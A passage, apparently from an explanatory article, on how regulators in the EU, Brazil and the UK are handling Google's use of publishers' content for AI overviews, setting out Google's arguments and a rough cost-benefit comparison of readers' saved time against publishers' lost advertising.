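The European Commission is investigating whether Google's use of online content for AI breaks competition rules, and Brazil's competition authority, CADE, has opened an inquiry that covers payment to publishers. Regulators can sometimes act on less proof than a court needs. Once the UK's CMA had given Google strategic market status, it had to show that its rules were effective and proportionate, but it didn't have to show that Google had broken the law.

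The British rules should also produce better evidence. In the first year, Google must report to the CMA every six months on how many publishers use each control. The CMA plans to monitor visits to publishers and any payment deals they reach with Google.

### Google's case and the reader's convenience

Google says AI features make people more satisfied with search and lead them to search more often, though Agarwal and Sen found no clear sign of either. Google also argues that people now ask new kinds of questions, and that this gives websites new ways to find an audience.

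Google also told the CMA that parts of the rules could put it "under heavier restrictions than its close AI rivals". Publishers, too, could lose more than they gained if the rules made Google's answers worse and people moved to chatbots that send fewer visitors. However, Google has a search crawler that publishers can't realistically block, and its smaller rivals don't.

Readers' convenience should count as well, and it may be worth more than the advertising publishers lose. In the experiment, overviews reduced clicks to websites by about 7.5 per person over two weeks, or 15 cents in advertising at 2 cents a click. If each overview saved 20 seconds, each person gained about 14 minutes. Even at $5 an hour, that time is worth over a dollar, more than seven times the lost advertising. On these figures, hiding overviews would be a wasteful way to fund publishers. Readers and publishers would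 both do better if Google kept the overviews and paid publishers the 15 cents.

The comparison depends on a guess about the time saved and leaves out some large losses. A visitor who subscribes is worth far more than 2 cents. Reporting that visits pay for can also benefit people who never read it, for example by stopping a council from wasting their taxes. And a parent who saves 20 seconds but keeps a tired child awake because the overview was wrong has gained nothing.

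Users in Peyronnet's model always prefer a direct answer, but they do best in the long run if the search engine limits how often it gives one, because even readers who care only about convenience need someone to write the pages.
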